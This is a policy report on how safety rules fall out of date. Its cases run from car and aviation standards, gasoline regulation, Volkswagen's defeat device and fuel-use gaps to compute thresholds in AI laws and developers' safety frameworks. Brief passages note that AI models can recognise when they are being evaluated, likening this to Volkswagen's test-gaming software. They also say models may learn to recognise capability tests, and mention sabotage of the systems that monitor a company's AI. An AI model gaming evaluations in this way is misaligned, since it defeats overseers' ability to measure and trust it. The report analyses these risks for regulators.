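American car standards are mostly performance standards, yet many assume that a person is driving. The brake standard sets maximum stopping distances but also requires a foot control. In the test for electronic stability control, a machine turns the steering wheel through set angles, so a car without a steering wheel could not take the test, even if it never skidded.

In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how the standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The agency replied in February 2016 that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" for several purposes. But it could not read the standards as waiving the requirement for a foot control, and said Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

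Such an exemption normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles that carry no people, applied for one in 2018 and received it in 2020. The exemption let it leave out mirrors and an ordinary windscreen, which its vehicles did not need. In March 2022 NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards for vehicles without manual controls so that, for instance, a rule about the driver's seat would work for a car without one. In September 2025 it announced plans to revise the standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights. A bill before the House of Representatives in early 2026 would raise the limit on exemptions to 90,000 vehicles a year and require a safety case for automated driving systems.

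Companies can avoid most of these problems by leaving the steering wheel and pedals in place, as Waymo did with the cars it used to build its driverless taxi service. But a car that meets every federal standard may still drive badly. The standards cover the vehicle, while states test and license drivers, so when software took over the driving, no federal standard covered how well it drove. Exemptions and amendments that remove references to a driver make the old rules workable, but they don't set a standard for driving ability.

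The United Nations rules, which Europe, Japan and many other countries use, have addressed driving itself. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first to cover a system that takes over the driving task. It originally applied only to lane-keeping at up to 60 kilometres per hour, a limit that a 2022 amendment raised to 130. It required the car to give a human time to take back control, so it too assumed a driver, though an inattentive one. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, also changed in 2022, so that an automated system that meets national rules can satisfy this requirement.

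In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote planned for June. The draft requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests and report on how its vehicles perform in use. This resembles the regime for North Sea platforms, but has the advantage that automated cars drive enough miles for regulators to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, at least for the more common kinds of crash.

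### Software assurance and neural networks

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test that code against the requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers must explain or remove any code that matches no requirement. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, also relies on tracing requirements and testing code.

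These methods suit programs that people write line by line. A neural network that recognises runways may consist of a short program that multiplies numbers, along with millions of weights set by training. Testing it on one photograph can run every line of the program, which gives complete code coverage but almost no evidence of how the network will respond to a runway in fog. No one can trace the requirement "recognise a runway" to particular weights either. Code coverage can still be measured accurately, but it no longer works as a proxy for danger.

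In 2019 the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. The committee published a list of gaps in existing methods in 2021 and began with systems that stop learning before they enter service. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance in 2021 and 2024 on what it calls "learning assurance", and made a formal regulatory proposal in November 2025. Its approach adds requirements that developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test on data not used in training.

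The car industry has taken a similar path. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm from a system that works as designed but misjudges a situation. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the use of AI in vehicles, and the American standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. All these documents shift attention from the code to the data and the developer's process. They fit neural networks much better, but auditing against them is far harder than counting tested lines of code, because an auditor has to judge whether, for example, a set of photographs represents every runway a pilot will meet.

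### Years from mismatch to new rule

The table counts from the year a regulator, or a body working with it, formally took up the mismatch, which had usually begun earlier.

| Case | Mismatch taken up | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 2006, early notice of a new rule | Part 53 in force, 2026 | 20 |
| US small aircraft | 2009, joint study | New Part 23 in force, 2017 | 8 |
| US cars without manual controls | 2016, reply to Google | Crash-protection standards amended, 2022 | 6, for one group of standards |
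| UN rules on automated driving | 2019, framework for future work | Draft general regulation, 2026 | 7, to a draft |
| Neural networks in European aviation | 2019, joint standards committee | EASA proposal, 2025 | 6, to a proposal |

By the earlier formula for durability, a rule that works for 20 years and then takes 20 to replace is valid only half the time. Technical difficulty does not explain all of the delay for reactors, since 13 years passed between the NRC's first notice and an order from Congress, and the NRC took seven more to finish. For much of that time, few companies were applying to build unusual reactors, so the agency had little reason to hurry. Exemptions may also have slowed reform by giving the most determined applicants another way to get approval.

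The next revision could be faster for reactors and small aircraft, because the NRC and the FAA have moved much of the detail into guidance and industry standards. The FAA accepted its first group of methods only nine months after the new Part 23 took effect. But a change made by notice or guidance usually attracts less public scrutiny than a rule amendment, even when it alters how safe a reactor or an aeroplane must be.

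## Statistical evidence on flexible and specific rules

Case histories can show how a particular rule went wrong, but comparing types of rule requires many places or firms under different rules in the same years. The closest example is American gasoline regulation. The federal government let refiners decide how to make fuel less polluting, while California also told them which compounds to limit.

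### Two kinds of gasoline rule

Ground-level ozone harms the lungs, and even short-term increases can cause more deaths. It forms in the air from nitrogen oxides and *volatile organic compounds* (VOCs), a large group of chemicals that includes fuel vapours. Some VOCs are almost 80 times as reactive as others.

From 1989, federal rules limited the total VOC emissions from gasoline, mainly in summer. From 1995, the areas with the worst ozone had to use "reformulated gasoline", which met a stricter limit. Refiners could meet either limit by removing whichever compounds they chose. In 1996, California began requiring gasoline in every county to meet a tighter limit on total VOC emissions and separate limits on the most reactive compounds.

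Auffhammer and Kellogg (2011), in *Clearing the Air?*, compared ozone readings immediately before and after each rule took effect, and checked them against readings from places without the rule. On average, the federal rules had no measurable effect. California's gasoline reduced ozone by 16 percent in the Los Angeles–San Diego area, the most polluted in the state, though the benefits elsewhere in California seemed limited.

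*Improving Air Quality by Reformulating Gasoline*, the economists' own summary in *Resources*, attributes the difference to how refiners complied. They met the federal limits as cheaply as they could, mainly by removing butane, which is easy to take out but forms little ozone. They left in olefins and aromatic hydrocarbons, which form much more ozone and cost more to remove. California limited those compounds specifically, so refiners could not comply there by relying on butane removal.

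An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a refiner must eliminate 100 tonnes of vapour. Removing a tonne of butane costs $1,000 and prevents one unit of ozone, while removing a tonne of a reactive compound costs $8,000 and prevents ten. An official who expects the refiner to remove equal amounts of each will predict a reduction of 550 units. But the cheapest way to comply is to remove only butane, which costs $100,000 and prevents 100 units. If the rule instead required a cut of 550 units, with each compound weighted by the ozone it forms, the refiner could still choose the method, but the cheapest choice would be to remove 55 tonnes of the reactive compound for $440,000.

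The federal rules therefore failed because they measured the wrong quantity, and flexibility let refiners exploit the error. But California's rule was stricter as well as more specific, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two. California's rule also cost more, at 8 to 11 cents a gallon against 1 to 1.5 cents for the federal rules, though Auffhammer and Kellogg roughly calculate that the lives saved were worth more than this.

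### The same fuels in cleaner cars

Aldy and Auffhammer (2023), in *Localizing Environmental Regulation*, rebuilt the original study's data, which ended in 2003, and extended them to later years. In 2004 the federal government began requiring much cleaner new cars and less sulphur in all gasoline, which made exhaust controls work better. The extended data therefore show how the older fuel rules performed when the cars changed.

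| Fuel rule | Change in ozone through 2003 | Change in ozone after 2003 | Effect on price per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reformulated gasoline | Down 3–5% | None found | Up 6–9 cents |
| Federal and state limits on how readily fuel evaporates | Down slightly less | Down 3% | Very small |
| California gasoline | Down 10–15% | Down more than 20% | Up about 25 cents, partly for other reasons |

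For the earlier period, the new estimates are close to the old ones, though they show a small benefit from federal reformulated gasoline. That benefit disappeared after 2003, in large part because newer cars emitted less to begin with. The rule was supposed to reduce nitrogen oxides by 22 percent. For a typical car from 2000, which emitted 600 milligrams per mile, that would be a reduction of 132 milligrams. For a typical car from 2010, which emitted 70 milligrams, it would be only 15.

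This is the closest thing to a measurement of how long a rule stays effective. After about nine years, refiners could still comply and inspectors could still check the fuel, but compliance no longer made a detectable difference to ozone. The public was not in greater danger, because the new cars and ordinary low-sulphur gasoline had produced most of the reduction in pollution. California was also tightening its standards for cars, which Aldy and Auffhammer caution may have inflated their estimate, so the state's better result after 2003 does not prove that specific rules last longer.

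### Laws that require plans

Fourteen states adopted management-based laws in the 1990s that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Some of these laws required little. Massachusetts, for example, did not require firms to carry out their plans, whereas California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow theirs.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare states that had laws requiring plants to make plans with states that did not. Plants subject to these laws reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, puts the effect at a 30 percent greater decline in certain kinds of toxic pollution. The effect tapered off about six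 years after a state adopted its law.

Coglianese and Jennifer Nash interviewed managers in Massachusetts to find out why. Firms had made the easiest and cheapest changes within a few years, after which many managers treated the planning as paperwork. The laws named no chemical process, so their wording could have stayed valid for decades, but they depended on managers' attention, which faded. The pollution did not necessarily come back, since a factory that has switched to a safer solvent may keep using it even if its later plans are worthless.

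The 30 percent figure also needs caution because plants report their own releases to the federal inventory that Bennear used, and a total in pounds does not distinguish a mild chemical from a very poisonous one. Another study of state programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found strong evidence that they could affect releases, but reported releases rose in some cases and fell in others. Firms can also avoid planning rules altogether. The National Academies committee on which Coglianese sat cites research on a similar rule for hazardous chemicals, which applied only above a certain quantity. Some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold, and kept some of them in unsafe conditions.

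Planning rules have also reduced illness from food. After several outbreaks, including one in 1996 from apple juice contaminated with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, the Food and Drug Administration required juice processors to use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP (FDA 2001). Under HACCP, a firm identifies what could contaminate its product, chooses the steps, such as heating, at which it can prevent this, and monitors them.

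Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used national outbreak records from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in a control group. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. The rule's benefits compared favourably with its estimated cost.

This is good evidence that the rule worked, but weaker evidence for planning alone. The juice rule also contained a performance standard, which required processing to reduce the number of the most resistant dangerous microbes at least 100,000-fold. A processor could choose heat, ultraviolet light or another method, but an inspector could ask for proof of the reduction. The study cannot separate the illnesses prevented by the plans from those prevented by the numerical standard.

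### How quickly building codes accept new methods

Prescriptive rules take longer to allow a better method in some places than in others. Oster and Quigley (1977), in *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, examined which American communities allowed four new house-building techniques in 1970, and when each had first allowed them. They tried to explain the differences using the characteristics of local firms, unions, building officials and housing demand.

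The education of the chief building official, the extent of unionisation and the relative size of local housebuilders all affected how the techniques spread. Technical doubts about safety would not explain this pattern, because a technique is about as safe in one town as in the next. Some people had a financial reason to resist, since labour-saving techniques reduce the work available. *Regulation and Property Values in the United States* gives the slow acceptance of plastic pipe as an example.

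This suggests that how long it takes to amend a standard depends heavily on who decides and who would lose from the change. However, Oster and Quigley did not compare prescriptive codes with performance-based ones or measure changes in the safety of houses. A poorly informed official might reject a new technique under either kind of code.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The gasoline rules failed because refiners openly and legally removed the wrong compounds, whereas Volkswagen broke the law. American regulators measured nitrogen oxides from its diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed driving schedule on rollers. Software in the cars monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses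 Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) measured the cars' emissions with portable instruments on routes chosen to represent conditions in large American cities. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, from a different manufacturer, generally met the standard, showing that a diesel car could comply on the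 road.

The affected four-cylinder cars went back to the 2009 model year, and EPA issued its notice in September 2015. The limit was clear and the law already banned such software, but for years the official test did not detect it. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that EPA then added tests designed to look for these devices. A manufacturer cannot easily program a car to recognise extra tests it does not know in advance. Developers and regulators face a related problem with AI models that can recognise when they are being evaluated.

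Europe was already moving towards road tests. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 modern diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. Most of the European data came from members of the working group that was adding road tests to vehicle approval. These tests became compulsory for new models in September 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but regulators later reduced this allowance.

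### Official and actual fuel use

European carmakers must meet targets for average carbon dioxide emissions. Until 2017 regulators took the figures from a laboratory test with gentle acceleration and generous tolerances, so manufacturers could legally lower their results by preparing cars for the test. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, report that cars first registered in 2001 emitted about 4 percent more on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 about 37 percent more. The gap grew by an average of 2.2 percentage points a year under a single test procedure.

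From 2017, a new laboratory test designed to better represent real driving gradually replaced the old one. From 2021, the European Union also required new cars to carry meters that record fuel use and distance. In data from about 8 million cars, conventional cars and ordinary hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 18 percent more than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19 percent more. Drivers' records on a German website suggest a smaller gap of 11 to 12 percent, which is also growing.

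Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap. Their official figure depends on a *utility factor*, the assumed share of driving done mainly on electricity. If a car burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres on its engine and none on its battery, a formula that assumes 80 percent electric driving gives an official figure of 1.4 litres. A driver who rarely charges the car and drives only 30 percent of the distance on electricity will burn 4.9 litres, three and a half times as much.

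On average, plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times as much as their official values. The gap was growing because the official formula assumes more electric driving for cars with a longer electric range. Ariadne (2025), a German research project, found that the official fuel use of petrol plug-in hybrids fell from 1.7 to 1.25 litres per 100 kilometres between 2021 and 2023, while real use rose slightly to around 6 litres.

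From 2018 to 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15 percent. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16 percent and real emissions by about 1 percent. Almost all of the real improvement therefore came from the growing number of battery electric cars, not from more efficient engines.

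The meters make this one of the few rules that include a continuing check on their proxy. According to the European Environment Agency, the law requires the European Commission to monitor whether the laboratory figures remain representative, and the Commission says that the effectiveness of the targets depends on this. But someone still has to act on the data. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reports that a correction to the utility factor took effect in 2025 and that another was due in 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections.

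### Air bags and medicine bottles

The first American tests of air bags and medicine bottles missed important harms even when nobody cheated. The air bag test used a dummy the size of an average adult man. An air bag that inflated quickly and hard enough to protect that dummy could kill a child or a small adult who sat close to it. The road-safety agency counted more than 290 deaths caused by air bags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, mostly in older models, though air bags saved far more people than they killed. In 2000 the agency issued a new standard that added dummies representing a small woman and children of several ages. Manufacturers met it with "smart" air bags, which can inflate more gently or not at all.

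The packaging rules focused on whether young children could open a bottle. The test also included adults, but they were all 45 or younger, and many older people struggled with bottles that passed. According to The Regulatory Review, frustrated adults left the caps off after opening the bottles, which increased the danger to children. In 1995 the Consumer Product Safety Commission changed the test to require that adults aged 50 to 70 be able to open and close the packages.

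Even so, Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, estimated in 1996 that the packaging had reduced young children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by up to 45 percent. A test with a serious gap may still be much better than no test, and a regulator can often correct it by testing more kinds of people. That remedy would not have stopped Volkswagen, because its software reacted to the laboratory procedure.

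### Gaps in the evidence

The National Academies committee concluded that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research "is lacking". Coglianese had complained of the same lack of research a year earlier. Of the studies described here, only those on gasoline compare a flexible rule with a more specific rule for the same hazard. Bennear compared having planning laws with having none, so that comparison cannot show whether a design standard or an emissions limit would have worked better.

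Air pollution and juice safety also suit statistical methods because researchers have many pollution readings or illnesses to count. Few high-hazard industries provide such data. The committee adds that most firms had some safety management before a law required it, so researchers must isolate the improvement the law caused. For example, an international drilling contractor that already followed British rules might change little when the United States introduced similar ones.

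Even for ordinary pollution, researchers often lack the records they need. *Retrospective analyses are hard* describes an attempt to evaluate a whole class of federal rules on toxic air pollution. Evaluating the whole class would have avoided the bias of choosing only interesting cases, but the researchers had enough data to study only 5 of the 13 manufacturing industries that the rules covered. The Volkswagen, air bag and packaging cases have the same selection bias, since all three are well-known failures.

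None of these studies was designed to measure how long a rule stayed valid. The nine years for reformulated gasoline and the six for pollution planning are not comparable, because cleaner cars ended the first effect and managers' loss of interest apparently ended the second. A proper comparison would follow a large sample of prescriptive, performance and management-based standards from the day they took effect, and record when each stopped reducing harm. Researchers would need to know what each rule was achieving at the start, but the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness* reports that fewer than half of member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into their rules.

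## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

AI laws are too new for researchers to measure their effects as they did with the gasoline rules. But most laws on highly capable models apply only above a certain amount of training compute, so researchers can at least count the operations used in training and see which models exceed the threshold. These thresholds are the clearest example in AI law of a rule that depends on how a product is made.

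### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, mainly its weights. A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 600 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or about 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP.

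*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes another method, which multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that, 30,000 chips would take about 104 days to train the model above. An inspector who has the figures for both methods can check whether the two estimates agree.

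That model is only 8 percent over the 10^26 threshold used in American state laws. With 27 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^25, which appears to be under the threshold. But published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal. The state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. If those stages took a tenth of all the training compute, the total would again be 1.08 × 10^26.

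*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists harder cases. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the wasted operations count toward the threshold. A future model might keep learning after its release, so that its training never ends. Developers also train models on text written by other models. The EU includes the computation used to produce this synthetic data, while the state definitions do not mention it.

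### Which laws use which line

| Law | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | A presumption of "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties | Duties apply since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
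| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Transparency duties, with more for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Similar duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (2026) | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits of the larger developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |

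The EU threshold allows exceptions in both directions. Under European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer above the threshold can argue, in exceptional cases, that its model poses no systemic risk. The state laws contain neither exception. Their definitions are "materially identical", as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes, so for now they avoid the patchwork that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. However, three state agencies could still count training operations differently.

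Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the 10^26 threshold was a rough proxy in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research had found that catastrophic risk begins at that amount of compute.

The federal government now has a scheme for frontier AI models that sets no numerical threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a recent order by President Trump created the voluntary scheme and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

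### Why training compute predicts less than it did

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that every nine months, these improvements do as much for language models as doubling training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves four times in three years. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order, would need only about 6 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is below even the EU threshold.

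Changes in architecture can have a similar effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If every token had passed through the whole network, training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

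The effect of reinforcement learning became clear with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which learned to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning once took about 1 percent of a model's training compute, but that observers put the share at 10 to 20 percent by 2025. The state laws count these operations, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more to a model's skill at mathematics or programming than one spent on pretraining. DeepSeek used the technique to turn V3 into R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of both skills.

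In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the 600-billion-parameter model from the first example generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, because each token needs about two operations per parameter. The EU's method adds these together, and the total of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP puts the small model over the EU threshold. The small model remains far below the state threshold however the compute is counted.

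The original text of New York's RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate site, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute used to distill it cost more than $5 million. The final version leaves distilled models out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This was a significant loss because a distilled copy could have many of the original model's dangerous abilities.

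None of the laws in the table bases its threshold on the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model like o1 reliably does better on many tasks when given more time to think, so its abilities depend partly on how much its user is willing to pay. Developers can also use dozens or hundreds of small models on one problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why such a group should be less dangerous than one large model merely because each member took less compute to train.

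### Models above and below the lines

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross that threshold in the coming months. Far fewer models have crossed the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring put the number at "only a handful" and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

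Models trained with less compute than the legal thresholds can be very capable. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the compute at the EU threshold and a thirtieth of that at the state threshold. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o3-mini crossed 10^26 operations. These examples are from 2024 and 2025, and skill at mathematics is not the same as the ability to help build a weapon. Outsiders also have to guess how much compute went into most newer models. Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods and compute.

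The thresholds therefore cover some models they should leave out and miss some they should cover, and no new number would correct both errors. A regulator may want a threshold to cover the world's leading models, or to cover models above a fixed level of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If that growth continued, the EU threshold, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, would have to rise to at least 6 × 10^26 by December 2026 to keep its place relative to the leading models. To keep covering models as capable as those it covered in 2023, it would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23, roughly a thousandth of that figure, assuming that algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate.

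### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds acknowledge most of these faults. Their best argument is that a threshold can be applied before a model exists, when nobody can test its abilities. A developer has to reserve chips and money for a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify the authorities when they commit the resources for pretraining.

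Early notice is especially valuable if dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Smaller early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* answers that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since a nearly correct calculation is still wrong.

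Training compute is also fairly easy to check, since a cloud company could confirm how many operations a customer bought without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared training runs as a separate problem, for which they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large groups of chips. A high threshold spares universities and most small companies, because the largest runs cost many millions of dollars. Erben and colleagues conclude that every other measure available before deployment is worse overall.

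*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the EU study, recommends using the threshold only to decide which developers must notify a regulator and evaluate their models. The evaluation results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

This is a good defence against the objection that the threshold covers too many models, since the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some testing and paperwork. It is a weaker defence when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody has to examine that model. The EU can still designate such a model, but the three states cannot. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage does encourage developers to report serious incidents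 with smaller models.

### Tested capability and developer spending

Legislators could instead apply the law to any model that shows a dangerous ability. This would avoid using compute as a proxy, and the EU already uses capability as its underlying criterion. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which ones matter and how to test for them. Developers would also have a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, because finding one would make them subject to the law. The wording of such a trigger could last for decades, like a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark, but the tests behind it would go out of date as models reached top scores or learned to recognise them.

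Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. They draft an illustrative trigger that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Medicines rarely change like this after they leave the factory, so drug regulators can sensibly approve one product at a time.

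A company-based law could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a training algorithm or an employee sabotaging the systems that monitor a company's AI. The list of companies spending a billion dollars a year on AI also changes more slowly than the methods they use, so legislators should find it easier to keep the law's trigger up to date.

The main weakness of a spending trigger would be that other companies could later reproduce a capability while spending too little to be covered. If a capability cost $1 billion to develop, and better algorithms halved the cost every nine months, another company could reproduce it three years later for about $60 million. The trigger would still cover the first company to reach the capability, and the government would have those three years to prepare. If AI budgets grew generally, the trigger would also cover companies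 far from the frontier. A company might also divide its spending among affiliates to avoid the trigger, but a law could count their spending together, as the state laws already do with revenue.

California, New York and Illinois already combine the two approaches, using a compute threshold to decide which developers are covered and a revenue threshold to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. New York originally defined its top tier by compute and switched to revenue in March 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor proxy for spending. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and stay in the lighter tier. A company with very high revenue is not covered at all if it trains every model with less than 10^26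 operations.

SB 1047 and the first version of New York's law covered a model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a condition like this exempts models that the law would once have covered. The final state laws omit it, so they will gradually cover smaller developers, though only with the lighter duties.

Another possible trigger is a model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a companion to the EU compute study, proposes a way to measure it. Reach is a suitable criterion for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bias, but a powerful model that its developer used only internally would have almost no reach.

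### Who can change the number

The European Commission has the strongest power to revise its threshold, because it can do so by *delegated act*, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, to relieve their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, and the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25 in September 2026. The legal procedure does not explain a delay of more than a year.

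One possible reason is that a higher threshold would reduce only one of the two errors. It would lighten the Commission's workload and exempt some developers of unremarkable models, but it would also exempt models more capable than those that worried legislators in 2023. American officials had a simpler choice when they kept raising the limit on supercomputer exports, at least until people learned to link ordinary computers together.

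California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition in SB 53. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general change it by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no recommendations as filed. The first deadline is in January 2027. SB 1047 might have allowed faster changes, since amendments proposed in a California State Assembly committee would have let a new state agency update that bill's definition from 2027.

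The other two states will start later. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires an office in the Department of Financial Services to report every year from January 2028 and allows it to recommend amendments. Illinois planned the same from January 2029. New York's office can also make rules to implement the law. This power probably does not allow it to replace a number in the statute, but might let it decide how developers should count synthetic data or failed training runs.

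The threshold in the 2023 executive order could be updated faster than any of the others. It was provisionally set at 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Commerce could replace it without asking Congress. But a president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue one, and this order was revoked before anyone had updated the threshold.

Frequent changes to the threshold would also disrupt developers' plans for large training runs, which they make months ahead. A company could find halfway through a run that the law now covered a model it had expected to be exempt. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews. If regulators also announced each new threshold well before it took effect, developers could plan around it, though some would probably hurry to finish a large model before then.

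## Which clauses of AI developers' safety frameworks have lasted

Some laws set thresholds by training compute because legislators cannot easily write a law about what a model can do. AI developers' own safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds instead. A company can also amend its framework in weeks, without a legislature or a public comment period, so the successive versions are a useful record of which clauses failed first. This speed lets a company repair outdated rules, but it also lets the company remove rules it finds inconvenient.

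### Three frameworks and their versions

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in October 2024 and February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth overall and the fifth of that year. The policy groups safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". The third, ASL-3, includes security against theft of the model's weights and filters that block help with weapons.

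OpenAI published a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and a second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would rewrite the framework, but the 2025 version apparently remained in force that autumn. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, revised it in February 2025 and issued a third version that September.

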